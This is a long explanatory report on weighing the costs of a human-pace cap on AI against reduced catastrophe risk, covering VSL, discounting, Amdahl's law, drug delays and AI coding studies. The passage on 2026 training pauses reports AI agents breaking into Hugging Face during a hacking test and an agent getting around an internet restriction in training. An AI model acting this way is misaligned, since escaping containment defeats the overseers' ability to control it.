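# The costs of capping AI-driven change at human working pace

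## What a human-pace cap on AI is, and what has to be weighed

A human-pace cap is a rule that keeps change driven by artificial intelligence (AI) no faster than people can propose, check and carry out each consequential step. Supporters want people to have time to catch errors before they spread, above all errors that could lead to an AI catastrophe, meaning an event caused by AI that kills most or all people or permanently ends human control. But a cap delays useful medicines, products and income as well as dangerous ones, and some people die or stay poor in the meantime. Economists can estimate both the losses from delay and the value of a small reduction in the risk of death, and deciding whether a cap is worth having requires both estimates for the same rule.

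Suppose a firm makes the software that patients use to book hospital appointments. An AI system could redesign the program in the morning, test it on a million simulated bookings by the afternoon and install it in every hospital that night. This is full pace, the speed of AI-driven change without the cap. Under the cap, a designer approves the new design, a tester checks the results and a hospital manager signs the release, which takes three weeks in total. One of them may notice that the new version drops patients who have no email address. If they find nothing wrong, patients have had to use the old program for three more weeks.

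The length of the delay depends largely on which steps count as "consequential". The million simulated bookings affect nobody, so the AI can run them at machine speed. It has to wait only at steps that affect other people or are hard to undo. A regulator who counted every internal test as consequential would make the delay many times longer for little gain in safety.

### Three versions of the rule

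People who call for slower AI mean different things by it. A cap on use limits AI's work in the economy, such as the booking software, and delays what existing systems could already deliver. A cap on AI research limits the work of building stronger AI, which AI systems now partly do themselves. Under this cap, firms may apply today's systems as fast as they like, but people must propose, check and approve each large step towards stronger ones. The pacing proposals of 2026 are roughly of this kind. A full pause stops work on stronger systems for a period, whether or not people could have kept up with it.

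A pause gives up more progress than a research cap of the same length. Under a cap, progress continues at whatever rate people can check it, and that rate rises as their checking tools improve. Katja Grace's *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022) distinguishes between a general slowdown in AI progress, a shift of effort towards safer work, and a halt to some categories of work until people have strong confidence in their safety. The halt has a medical precedent. Grace notes that the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. The ban did not cause all of those deaths, since a vaccine might have failed its trials or reached few of the people at risk. But a halt that requires proof of safety can last for decades if it also forbids the trials needed to prove it.

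### The safety argument from speed

The safety case for a cap rests on reaction time. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* compares AI-driven change to driving ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, and AI Impacts is a group that studies the long-run effects of AI). A car's stopping distance includes the ground it covers before the driver reacts, so perfect brakes don't help a driver who has no time to press them. Advancing AI may likewise bring very rapid change in AI itself, in other technologies and in society. People need time to notice a problem, understand it and choose a response, so faster change leaves them with less control. At some speed they no longer have any meaningful part in events, and a future they don't help choose is likely to be bad by human standards.

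Different versions of the cap limit different kinds of speed. AI Impacts lists the speed at which AI systems act, the speed at which developers produce new AI, the speed at which AI yields other technologies such as weapons, and the speed of the social change that follows. A cap on use slows AI's actions and the social change. Only a research cap or a pause slows a laboratory in which AI systems build their successors within weeks.

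AI Impacts also records objections. AI may speed up the detection of dangers and the response to them, as well as the dangers themselves. Nobody knows whether AI will accelerate progress much more than earlier technologies did, or how much deliberate steering has mattered to civilisation's survival. The argument also seems to justify alarm about a wide range of technologies, including many that have done no great harm. The first objection matters most for a cap, because a rule that slows every use of AI also slows the defensive uses. The argument also includes no numbers, so people who accept all of it can still disagree by a factor of a thousand about how much risk a cap would remove.

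### Aguirre's proposal: tools in human hands

Out of similar worries, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that governments should close the "gates" to AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence at or above the level of the best humans. Governments would measure the computation used to train and run AI systems and set hard limits on both, so that AI becomes neither too powerful nor too fast. Developers who combined the three properties anyway would face strict liability for harm. Firms would instead build what Aguirre calls Tool AI, which lacks at least one of the three properties and leaves the key decisions to people. This goes further than a human-pace cap, which would let a firm build a highly capable general system as long as the system waited for people at each consequential step.

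*Engineering the future*, the chapter of Keep The Future Human on what to build instead, argues that humanity "may lose surprisingly little", because biologists and chemists with powerful tools would still speed up medicine. It concedes that curing all diseases would take longer, and calls this "a real cost". It accepts the delay for two reasons. Medical advances would be of little use after a global conflict or a social collapse brought on by AI, and the benefits would remain available, so almost everyone could still have them later.

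The second reason is weaker than it looks because of the word "almost". Waiting does little harm to later generations or to people who live to see the end of it, but it does great harm to people who die of cancer in the meantime, who get none of the benefit. They could number thousands or many millions, depending on how long the wait lasts and how much sooner the cures would have come at full pace.

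### The units of the comparison

**Opportunity cost** is the value of what people give up when they choose one thing over another. If the new booking program would save patients 500 hours a day, a 20-day delay would lose them 10,000 hours. *HHS Standard Values for Regulatory Analysis, 2026* (Kearsley, 2026) gives $20.27 as the value that the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) puts on an hour of unpaid time, so the opportunity cost of the delay would be about $203,000.

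That sum is right only if the program would otherwise have been in use on the first day. Analysts measure delay against the **counterfactual**, which is what would have happened without the rule. If receptionists need eight days of training no matter who approves the program, hospitals would start using it on day 9 without the cap. Under the cap they would start on day 21, because the training can overlap with the checks. The cap therefore delays use by 12 days, a loss of about $122,000, and the first figure overstated the loss by two-thirds.

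Weighing deaths also requires a unit. The **value of a statistical life (VSL)** is the total a group would pay for small risk reductions that together prevent one expected death. *Mortality Risk Valuation*, a page from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives an example in which 100,000 people would each pay $100 on average to lower their risk of dying over the next year by 1 in 100,000. The group could expect one fewer death and would pay $10 million in total, so the VSL is $10 million. This is not an estimate of what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

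Current official figures are mostly higher than that round number:

- The Department of Transportation (DOT) uses $14.2 million for analyses with 2025 as base year, in the March 2026 update of DOT's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021).
- HHS uses $14.1 million for risks in 2026, with a low estimate of $6.6 million and a high one of $21.5 million, all in 2025 dollars.
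- EPA uses $10.7 million in 2022 dollars, the central estimate in EPA's *Mortality Risk Valuation Estimates* (2024).

Inflation explains only part of the gap, since DOT's figure for 2022 was $12.5 million. EPA bases its estimate on 26 values, from $1.34 million to $30.23 million, in studies published between 1974 and 1991. It warns that these values may reflect outdated attitudes to risk and income. *Value of Statistical Life*, which pools seven meta-analyses, estimates $8.0 million, with a 90% confidence interval from $2.4 million to $14.0 million. An analyst who starts from the HHS figure should at least repeat the calculation at 50% and 150% of it, which is about the range HHS allows.

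Agencies also choose when to apply a value of a statistical life. In January 2026, EPA said it would no longer put a dollar value on the health benefits of its rules on fine particles and ozone, though it would still estimate what the rules cost industry, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026). EPA's spokeswoman said that not monetising an effect does not mean ignoring it. Still, when one side of a comparison is in dollars and the other is only described in words, the dollar figures tend to get more weight. A study of an AI cap would have the same bias if it priced the delayed products but only described the averted risk.

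The **value of a statistical life-year (VSLY)** applies the same idea to one added year of life. It matters for a cap because medical delays mostly affect old and sick people, who have fewer years to gain. HHS divides the VSL of $14.1 million by the remaining years of a 40-year-old. Those come to 40.7 years, or 23.1 when later years are discounted at 3% a year, which gives $611,000 per life-year. At 7%, the years fall to 13.7 and the value of each rises to $1,030,000. A treatment that gives a patient five more years is worth about $2.8 million at the 3% rate, against $14.1 million if the analyst counts one statistical life. EPA does not recommend the life-year method, which assumes that every year of life has the same value. Some empirical studies contradict the method's assumptions. The two methods can give values that differ fivefold for the same deaths, so a careful estimate of delay shows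 both.

**Discounting** counts later benefits for less than present ones, and the discount rate is the yearly rate at which it does so. At 3%, $100 that arrives in ten years counts as $74 today; at 7% it counts as $51. The White House budget office used 7% and 3% in its 2003 instructions to agencies, revised them in 2023, and went back to the 2003 text in January 2025 (Cordes 2026, *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*). The 2023 version had a central rate of 2% (*Circular A-4*, 2025). The British government uses 3.5%, made up of 1.5% for impatience and 2% for expected growth. Cordes favors about 3%, with 2% and 4 or 5% as alternatives.

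EPA advises analysts to discount future reductions in the risk of death like any other benefit. HHS raises the value of a statistical life as incomes grow, to $15.6 million by 2035. A death prevented in 2035 then counts in 2026 as about $12.0 million at a 3% discount rate and $8.5 million at 7%. The choice of rate matters more over longer spans: $100 in 75 years counts today as about $11 at 3% and 63 cents at 7%. Most of the delay costs of a cap fall within a few decades, while some of the benefits of avoiding a catastrophe come in the centuries after, so a high rate weakens the case for the cap more than the case against it.

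A **hazard rate** is the chance that an event happens in a given month or year if it has not happened already. If the hazard rate of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, the chance of one within ten years is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%. A cap that halved the rate would reduce that chance to 4.9%. A cap that postponed a dangerous step without anyone learning to make it safer would lower the hazard rate during the wait, but the full danger would return afterwards.

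### The ledger

These units fit into one sum:

*net value of a cap = (risk removed × value of what is at stake) − benefits delayed − new risks created*

| Term | What the analyst has to find | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Risk removed | The fall in the probability of an AI catastrophe | *How much risk a slower pace might remove* |
| Value of what is at stake | What avoiding a catastrophe is worth, and whether a VSL built for small risks can measure it | *What it is worth to reduce the risk of an AI catastrophe* |
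| Benefits delayed | The length of the delay, and the lives, health and income lost per year of it | *How to measure the delay a cap causes*; *How deaths from slow drug approval have been counted*; *What Covid-19 vaccines and driverless cars show about delay*; *How to value a year's delay in medicine and science* |
| New risks created | Dangers that grow because defenders and safety researchers also slow down | *Risks a cap adds by slowing defence and safety research* |
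| The whole sum | The best length of a wait, and a total with numbers in it | *How long to wait: models that set deaths from delay against catastrophe risk*; *A worked comparison with numbers, and the common mistakes* |

Setting a cap's net value to zero gives the break-even risk reduction, which is the smallest cut in the probability of catastrophe that would justify the cap. If a catastrophe would destroy 1,000 times as much value as the cap would lose through delayed benefits and new risks, the cap has to lower that probability by at least 0.1 percentage points. An analyst who cannot estimate how much a cap would reduce the risk can still calculate this threshold and ask whether a reduction that large is plausible.

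The costs and benefits of a cap have to be counted over the same people. The 2003 US instructions, now in force again, direct agencies to count effects on US residents and to report effects abroad separately. A delayed drug harms patients in every country, and a catastrophe would kill people in every country, so an analyst who counts deaths from delay worldwide but deaths from catastrophe only at home is comparing different populations.

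Adding up gains and losses this way also has an ethical limit. The EPA explains that a policy passes a benefit-cost test when those who gain could, in principle, compensate those who lose. Under a cap, many of the losers are patients who die before a treatment arrives, and many of the gainers are people not yet born, so the gainers could not compensate the losers even in principle.

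## How to measure the delay a cap causes

As in the booking software example, the only loss from a cap is the time between when people would get a benefit at full pace and when they get it under the cap. The length of that delay depends on what else slows the work down.

A cap adds no delay where another limit is tighter, and other limits already hold back much of the economy. The Gradient's 2023 essay *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* gives the example of London Underground drivers, who earn close to twice the national median although technology that could replace some or all of them has existed for decades. Regulation and complicated physical work slow down housing, energy, transport and healthcare, which together make up over a third of US output. Demand is also a limit, since producing something faster gains little if people don't want more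 of it.

### Amdahl's law

The computer architect Gene Amdahl described in 1967 how much a whole job speeds up when only part of it does. **Amdahl's law** is

*speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)*

Here *p* is the share of the original time spent on the part that gets faster, and *s* is how many times faster that part becomes. A job that took one unit of time now takes 1 − *p* for the unchanged part plus *p*/*s* for the faster part, and the speed-up is the old time divided by the new. If AI does half of a job 100 times faster, the whole job goes only 1.98 times faster. Even with infinite *s*, the speed-up can't exceed 1/(1 − *p*), which is 2 in this case. The Gradient has a toy economy with the same pattern, in which AI makes writing articles 100 times faster but doesn't speed up construction, and the economy only doubles in size.

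To price a cap, the analyst applies the law twice and subtracts. For a job that originally took *T* years,

*delay = T × p × (1/s under the cap − 1/s at full pace)*

The first increases in speed save the most time. If a cap lets people do a four-year task ten times faster than before, the task takes 0.4 years. Working without the cap at 1,000 times the old speed would save less than five more months. A cap that allows a tenfold speed-up therefore causes much less delay than you would expect from the ratio of the two speeds.

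The law assumes that the stages happen one after another, that the unchanged stages take as long as before, and that the amount of work stays the same. Each assumption can fail. Stages may overlap, as in the house example, which shortens the delay. AI may also shorten stages that looked fixed, which lengthens the delay. And when work gets cheaper, people may start more of it, so a cap would prevent some projects as well as postpone others.

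### A drug pipeline

Without AI, a hypothetical drug needs four years of discovery, in which chemists look for a promising molecule, and six years of human trials and regulatory review. At full pace, AI cuts discovery to 0.4 years, and the drug reaches patients after 6.4 years. Under the cap, people check and approve each step of the search, so AI only halves the discovery time and the drug reaches patients after eight years, 1.6 years later. Comparing only the discovery stages would overstate the delay, because the cap makes discovery take five times as long but makes the whole process only 25% longer.

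Suppose full-pace AI also shortens trials and review from six years to four, while the cap leaves them at six. The drug then arrives after 4.4 years at full pace, and the cap delays it by 3.6 years. This assumption more than doubles the estimated delay.

Real pipelines are longer. *How to improve R&D productivity* (Paul et al., 2010), a study of drug development costs by researchers at Eli Lilly, assumed a total of 13.5 years: 4.5 years from choosing a biological target to having a finished molecule, one year of laboratory and animal testing, 6.5 years of human trials, and 1.5 years from submission to launch. Animal tests need time for harm to appear, so it is safer to apply the AI speed-ups only to the first 4.5 years. The delay is then 1.8 years if AI doesn't shorten trials or review, and about 4.5 years if full pace also cuts both by a third.

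| Case | Years at full pace | Years under the cap | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrative pipeline, AI speeds up discovery only | 6.4 | 8.0 | 1.6 |
| Illustrative pipeline, full pace also shortens trials and review | 4.4 | 8.0 | 3.6 |
| Paul and colleagues' stages, AI speeds up discovery only | 9.5 | 11.3 | 1.8 |
| Paul and colleagues' stages, full pace also cuts trials and review by a third | 6.8 | 11.3 | 4.5 |

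When the delay begins matters as well as how long it lasts. If AI speeds up only discovery, a cap that starts today doesn't delay any drug already in trials. In the illustrative pipeline, patients would notice nothing for about six years, and from then on new drugs would reach them later than at full pace. If AI could also speed up trials, the cap would delay drugs now in testing too, and the losses would begin almost at once. An analyst who counts a full year of lost medicine from the cap's first day is in effect assuming that AI can speed up trials.

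Clinical results so far show faster drug discovery with AI, followed by ordinary trials. Insilico Medicine used AI to find both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease. Xu and colleagues (2025) reported a trial of the drug in *Nature Medicine*. Among 71 patients, those on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity in 12 weeks, while those on placebo lost 20. That is encouraging, but only 18 patients took that dose, and the trial's main purpose was to test safety. Insilico took about 18 months to go from target to candidate molecule. The drug had entered human trials by early 2022, and this mid-stage result came out in June 2025, with larger trials still to do.

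Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug, has gone further. Takeda reported in December 2025 that two late-stage trials of the drug had met their main goals. Its discoverers relied heavily on physics simulations as well as machine learning, so people disagree about whether to call it AI-designed. Both drugs went through the usual sequence of trial phases.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) expects AI to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade, but expects slower gains in drug development because its experiments are slow and expensive. Measuring the effect of 12 weeks of treatment takes at least 12 weeks, but AI might speed up the office work in a trial, which includes recruiting patients, signing contracts with hospitals, cleaning data and writing the regulatory submission. To choose between a delay of 1.6 years and one of 3.6, an analyst has to split the trial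 years into time that AI can't shorten and time that it might. The number of people who die during the delay and the monetary value of a lost year of medicine are separate estimates.

### What AI has done to software so far

Software is the best place to test these ideas, because AI already does much of the work and developers keep dated records of every step. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main platform for shared code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did afterwards. They distinguished three generations of tools: autocomplete, which suggests code as the developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that complete tasks alone.

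The gains from AI tools shrink at each step between producing code and people using the software. Developers who adopted all three kinds of tool produced about 17 times as many lines of code, made 180% more commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 50% more projects and released 30% more finished versions. In four large app stores, the number of new apps rose, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not.

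Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another, is 0.25. If it were zero, the inputs would be useful only in fixed proportions, like bicycle frames and wheels, and more code without more review would be worthless. At 0.25, extra code helps a little. In the standard formula, with equal weights on both inputs and human effort held fixed, an unlimited supply of code would raise the stage's output by only 26%.

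These numbers allow a rough estimate of how much a cap would reduce output. Autocomplete keeps a person in charge of every line, so a world with autocomplete and no agents resembles a strict human-pace cap. Developers with autocomplete alone made 40% more commits and 10% more releases. Moving from autocomplete to agents doubled commits but raised releases by only 18%. On this evidence, a cap that banned coding agents would have reduced developers' releases by about 15%, and the software that people use by considerably less. The study has no direct measure of code quality and leaves out most software that firms write for their own use.

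The second study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), includes data on review. It followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at one mid-sized software company. A pull request is a batch of changes that a developer submits for review before they enter the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double their pull requests within a year. The monthly average per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the earlier figure.

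AI did not cause all of that rise. He and colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after adopting AI with the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same that month, and their main estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Two other methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give average effects of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these understate a gain that grows with practice. They treat their results as an upper bound for the industry because the company paid for unlimited AI tools and had a lot of new code, where the gains were largest.

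Human reviewers couldn't keep up with pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from 19% to 84%. Developers did not undo merged changes more often than before, but this is weak evidence about quality because it misses flaws that nobody has noticed yet and code that will be hard to maintain.

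*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes a more extreme case. Jarred Sumner created Bun, a widely used toolkit for running JavaScript programs. He wanted to translate its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust, which prevents many memory errors. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. With up to 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude working at once, he did it between 3 and 14 May 2026, for about $165,000 at list prices. Other copies of Claude checked each piece of new code for faults, and the code had to pass an existing test suite with more than a million checks before he merged it. He later found and fixed 19 new faults. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, so he has a reason to present the project favorably, but the code and test results are public.

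Users of the public version waited much longer than 11 days. Bun (2026) announced the first stable release of the Rust version on 20 August, 14 weeks after the merge. Some users got it earlier through Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Sumner reports that Claude Code had run on the new version since 17 June, and Willison (2026), a programmer, found signs of this when he inspected his own copy in July. The stable release also contained many other new features, so the port can't account for all of the 14 weeks.

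If a port written by hand had needed the same 14 weeks before release, the whole process would have taken 463 days instead of 109. The translation was 33 times faster, but reaching a stable release was about four times faster.

### Is the human bottleneck a fixed limit?

On one reading of these results, a cap causes little delay wherever people are already the slowest step, because AI has only made the fast steps faster. The 30% gain in releases and the slow trials in medicine both support this. On the other reading, full pace would remove the human step, so today's small gains are weak evidence of how much delay a cap would cause later. For example, the company that He and colleagues studied let machines do much of the reviewing instead of waiting for its reviewers.

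If the company had kept the old number of pull requests per reviewer, its output could have grown only as fast as the pool of reviewers, by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3.1. That rule would have roughly halved the number of changes. This is an upper limit on the loss, since reviewers might have become faster. Pull requests are also a poor measure of value.

The wider evidence on whether human review is being removed is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code for AI research from 224 organisations. Throughout the period, people other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests without traces of AI. The rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with traces of AI, but this gap disappeared when the study weighted contributors differently. The only clear fall was among the heavily automated contributors that the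 study calls fleet operators, whose review rate dropped from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

In software, the second reading already describes the most automated teams, and the first describes most of the others. An analyst should use the first for the next year or two and let the estimated delay from the cap rise over time. How steeply it rises depends on which human steps machines can take over without a loss of quality, and there is still little evidence on that. In medicine, the first reading should hold for longer, because some of the slow steps happen in patients' bodies.

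The delay depends as much on the cap's wording as on the forecast. Sumner decided to port Bun, watched the work, read a good deal of the code and merged it himself. If the cap applies only to the decisions to start and to merge, he almost complied with it, and it would have delayed the port by days. If the cap required a person to read all of the million lines that the port added, the reading would have taken about 2,000 hours at an illustrative 500 lines an hour. That is a full working year for one person, and it would have undone nearly the whole gain.

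### Can society absorb change faster than a cap would allow?

Some advocates of slower AI make the stronger claim that an economy can adapt to new technology only at a certain rate, and that faster progress brings no benefit. Contracts run for years, students take years to train, and voters can replace a government only at elections. On this view, releasing a new chatbot a few months after the last one gives society nothing it wouldn't get from releasing it several years later, so a cap at the rate of adaptation would cause no loss.

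The public may be unable to take in new products as fast as developers now make them, which would explain why there are more apps but no more use of them. But each release doesn't start its own separate period of adjustment, because firms can skip versions, much as some countries adopted mobile phones without building many landlines. Adjustment can also be quick. In the company that He and colleagues studied, developers who took up AI produced about 1.5 times their earlier output after three months and 2 times after nine. Some benefits need hardly any adjustment. For example, a patient with a newly treatable cancer can be treated before the labour market settles.

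The claim would also weaken the case for a cap on AI use. If slow absorption already kept AI from changing society faster than the cap allows, the cap would change nothing, so it would cost nothing and remove no danger. A cap on AI research could still reduce risk, since a laboratory can build stronger systems long before the rest of the economy has absorbed the old ones.

*Too Fast to Adjust* (2026), a working paper from the Inter-American Development Bank, models what happens when AI displaces workers who do routine tasks and retraining programs have limited places. Faster adoption displaces the same number of people in a shorter time, so the queue for retraining grows, and some people get discouraged and leave the workforce for good. For illustration, suppose a million workers lose their jobs evenly over ten years and the programs can take 100,000 a year, so nobody has to wait. If the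 same losses come within five years, half a million people are still in the queue at the end.

In the model, the best speed of adoption is above zero but below the speed firms choose, because firms ignore the crowding they cause in the retraining queue and the permanence of workers' exits. Beyond the best speed, faster change adds more costs than benefits, but the model doesn't measure how far today's pace is from that point. More retraining places raise the best speed, which suggests expanding retraining as an alternative to the cap. The ledger should subtract adjustment costs from the benefits that a cap on use delays. A year's delay in labour-saving software costs less than a year of the software's gross output if it also keeps some people in work, whereas delaying a drug brings almost no such offsetting gain.

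### The training pauses of 2026

In 2026 two leading AI companies delayed their own work for safety reasons. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for good results, for the models it was preparing to release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), this pause lasted two weeks, and the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported that the company had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and had paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks.

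OpenAI stopped again in September 2026, more broadly, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on internet access and queried an outside chatbot. OpenAI said it would pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, so the pause had no set end date. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported.

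All of these stopped particular kinds of work completely and did not limit the speed of the rest. They followed containment failures and were to last until engineers had repaired the safeguards. A human-pace cap would instead have slowed the work for as long as the rule was in force.

A two-week pause puts a company at most two weeks behind, unless it loses staff or customers in the meantime, and the gap doesn't grow afterwards. Under a cap that makes research take 1.5 times as long, a company is six months behind by the time it has made a year's worth of full-pace progress, and a year behind by the time it has made two years' worth. Multiplying the cost of the August pause by 26 would therefore give a poor estimate of the cost of a year under a cap.

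The baseline for measuring delay should include the pauses companies would make on their own when their systems misbehave. If GPT-6.1 Astra would have gone unreleased with or without a cap, the cap did not delay it. An analyst who assumes uninterrupted progress without a cap will overstate the delay a cap causes, and will also credit it with preventing dangers that the companies would have prevented themselves.

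## How deaths from slow drug approval have been counted

Governments already make new medicines wait until people have checked them. Since the 1970s, economists have estimated how many people die during the wait, mostly in the United States, where the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a firm may sell a new drug. They study two losses. **Drug lag** is the extra time that patients wait for a drug because approval is slow. **Drug loss** is the drugs that firms never develop because regulation makes them too slow or too costly to bring to market. Capping AI-driven change at human working pace could cause both, so the methods and mistakes in these studies matter to anyone who wants to estimate the harm from such a cap.

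### What the 1962 amendments changed

A 1938 law already required firms to show the FDA that a new drug was safe. In 1961, doctors in West Germany noticed an epidemic of birth defects among babies whose mothers had taken the tranquilliser thalidomide during pregnancy. The drug harmed about 10,000 babies worldwide. The United States escaped the disaster because the FDA had put off approving the drug. In 1962, Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments. According to *Theory Evidence and Examples of FDA Harm* (2020), the amendments required firms to prove that a drug was effective as well as safe, removed the FDA's deadline for decisions, and gave the agency extensive powers over how firms test drugs on people.

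Thalidomide was a weak argument for these changes. The problem was the drug's safety, and the 1938 law had already kept it off the American market, as the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly Overcaution* points out. Longer testing might not have revealed the danger, since 13 of 22 later animal experiments failed to show it, according to Gieringer's *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval* (1985).

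The better argument was that firms sold many drugs that did not work. By the early 1970s, reviewers had judged about 600 medicines approved between 1938 and 1962 ineffective and forced them off the market. But stricter regulation made drug development slower and more expensive. Gieringer reports that by 1976 a new drug cost about $24 million to develop, 10 to 20 times as much as in the early 1960s, and took most of a decade instead of a couple of years.

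### How the count works

The basic sum has three factors:

*lives lost = lives saved per year at full use × years of delay × share of patients who would have used the drug*

Suppose a drug would save 10,000 lives a year if every suitable patient took it, approval comes two years late, and 60% of patients end up taking it. If the delay pushes back every later stage of the drug's spread by two years, it causes 12,000 deaths. But doctors may read about the drug while they wait, and adopt it so quickly after approval that use catches up with the level it would have reached without the delay. In that case, the delay only causes deaths during those two years. If 10% of patients would have taken the drug in the first year and 20% in the second, that is 3,000 deaths.

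Estimates of deaths from slow approval depend heavily on when the delay is said to begin, as the case of beta-blockers, a family of heart drugs, shows. In November 1981 the FDA approved one of them, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks, and estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 American lives a year. The trial behind the decision had appeared seven months earlier, and Gieringer calculates that about 4,000 to 5,800 people died in those seven months who could have lived. He notes that some evidence for beta-blockers dated from 1974, and counting from then raises the estimate to 45,000 to 70,000 deaths.

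Gieringer's larger figure depends on hindsight. Beta-blockers are now known to prevent second heart attacks, but in 1974 regulators had early evidence of a kind that often fails to hold up. The figure also doesn't account for the third factor. Doctors in the United States could already prescribe propranolol, an older beta-blocker, for the same purpose, though many were reluctant to prescribe a drug for a use the FDA hadn't approved.

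William Wardell, a clinical pharmacologist and a leading critic of the drug lag, estimated in 1978 that another beta-blocker, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol also appears in Gieringer's list of drug accidents, with about 1,000 casualties in Britain between 1969 and 1975. Doctors there discovered its side effects only after patients had taken it for a combined 250,000 years, far more than any trial before approval would cover. With nearly four times Britain's population, the United States might have had almost 4,000 casualties. That is still fewer than the 10,000 lives a year the drug would have saved if Wardell was right. But a count of the lives lost by keeping practolol out has to subtract these injuries, which nobody could have predicted at the time.

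### Peltzman's missing drugs

The first careful study of the amendments, Peltzman (1973), counted new drugs rather than deaths. It compared the number of drugs with new active chemicals that firms introduced each year with an estimate of how many they would have introduced if the market had gone on as before. According to *Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021), the study found that the amendments cut the number from 41 a year to 16.

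A fall of that size would be good news if the missing drugs were useless, so Peltzman used sales to check whether they were. Doctors stop prescribing drugs that don't work, so if the FDA was now keeping such drugs out, new drugs should have held on to their sales better after 1962 than before. They didn't, and drugs that the American Medical Association rated ineffective even took a slightly larger share of sales. Peltzman concluded that the amendments cost patients about as much as a tax of 5 to 10% on their drug purchases.

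Critics answered that regulation did not cause the whole fall in new drug introductions. The fall began some months before the amendments took effect, and other countries had a similar decline. After thalidomide, firms may also have voluntarily become more careful because the public wanted safer drugs. Peltzman's best evidence against this is that introductions in the United States fell by 54% relative to those in Britain, a gap that a cause affecting both countries equally can't explain. A later study by the economist Steven Wiggins, which used only data from the 1970s, found that regulation had cut new introductions by 60%.

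Peltzman's dollar figures are weaker than his drug counts because he valued drugs by what buyers paid for them. As Gieringer says, people have paid large sums for worthless and even harmful patent medicines. Counting lives avoids that problem but has others.

### Gieringer's count in lives

Gieringer asked physicians and pharmacologists how much of the fall in deaths from 11 diseases between 1950 and 1977 they would credit to new drugs. He combined their answers with his own reading of the mortality statistics and estimated that, by 1977, new drugs were preventing 50 to 102 deaths a year per 100,000 people, or 100,000 to 204,000 a year in a population of about 200 million.

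If every drug had arrived a year later, each year's gain would have been only as large as the previous year's. The losses over the whole period would then add up to one year's gain at the final level. Spread over 27 years, this comes to 37,000 to 76,000 lives per decade for each year of delay. The FDA was then taking 8 to 19 months to approve important new drugs, which gives Gieringer his range of 21,000 to 120,000 lives lost per decade. (The low end leaves out tuberculosis, whose main drugs came before 1950.)

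Between 70 and 80% of the deaths that Gieringer attributes to slow drug approval come from delays to drugs for high blood pressure and the strokes it causes. But patients were slow to start using those drugs even after they were approved. They had been available since the 1950s, yet around 1960 only 11.9% of Americans with high blood pressure had it under control, and use took off only after a public education campaign in the early 1970s. Approving the first drug a year earlier might therefore have saved very few lives. Gieringer admits that his method may overstate the loss for this reason, although he also blames the FDA for the slow uptake, because for years it approved the drugs only for severe cases.

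To estimate what the rules prevented, Gieringer listed 11 drug accidents around the world between 1950 and 1980, which killed about 5,100 people and disabled 18,000. If the United States had suffered the same casualty rate as other developed countries, it would have had another 1,000 deaths and 8,000 injuries over the 30 years. He rounded this up generously to 5,000 casualties per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case.

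His two totals use roughly the same baseline. He measured the benefit of American rules against those of other countries, and the US General Accounting Office found that approval in four of five foreign countries took 6 to 18 months less, which is close to the delay he assumed. A bigger problem is that his list contains only accidents that happened. It misses the harm prevented when a firm drops a dangerous drug after a trial, or never tries to sell one because it expects the FDA to refuse. It also misses the harm done when a patient takes a useless drug instead of one that works. His count of the harm from delay, in turn, leaves out non-fatal illness and drugs that firms never developed. The estimate supports his conclusion that delay did substantial harm, but not a precise ratio of lives lost to lives saved.

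### Faster review after 1992

The Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992 let the FDA charge drug firms fees and required the agency to meet review-time targets in return. Review times fell by 6 to 7% a year under the 1992 law and by 3 to 4% a year after its renewal in 1997. This let economists study the effects of a speed-up instead of a slowdown.

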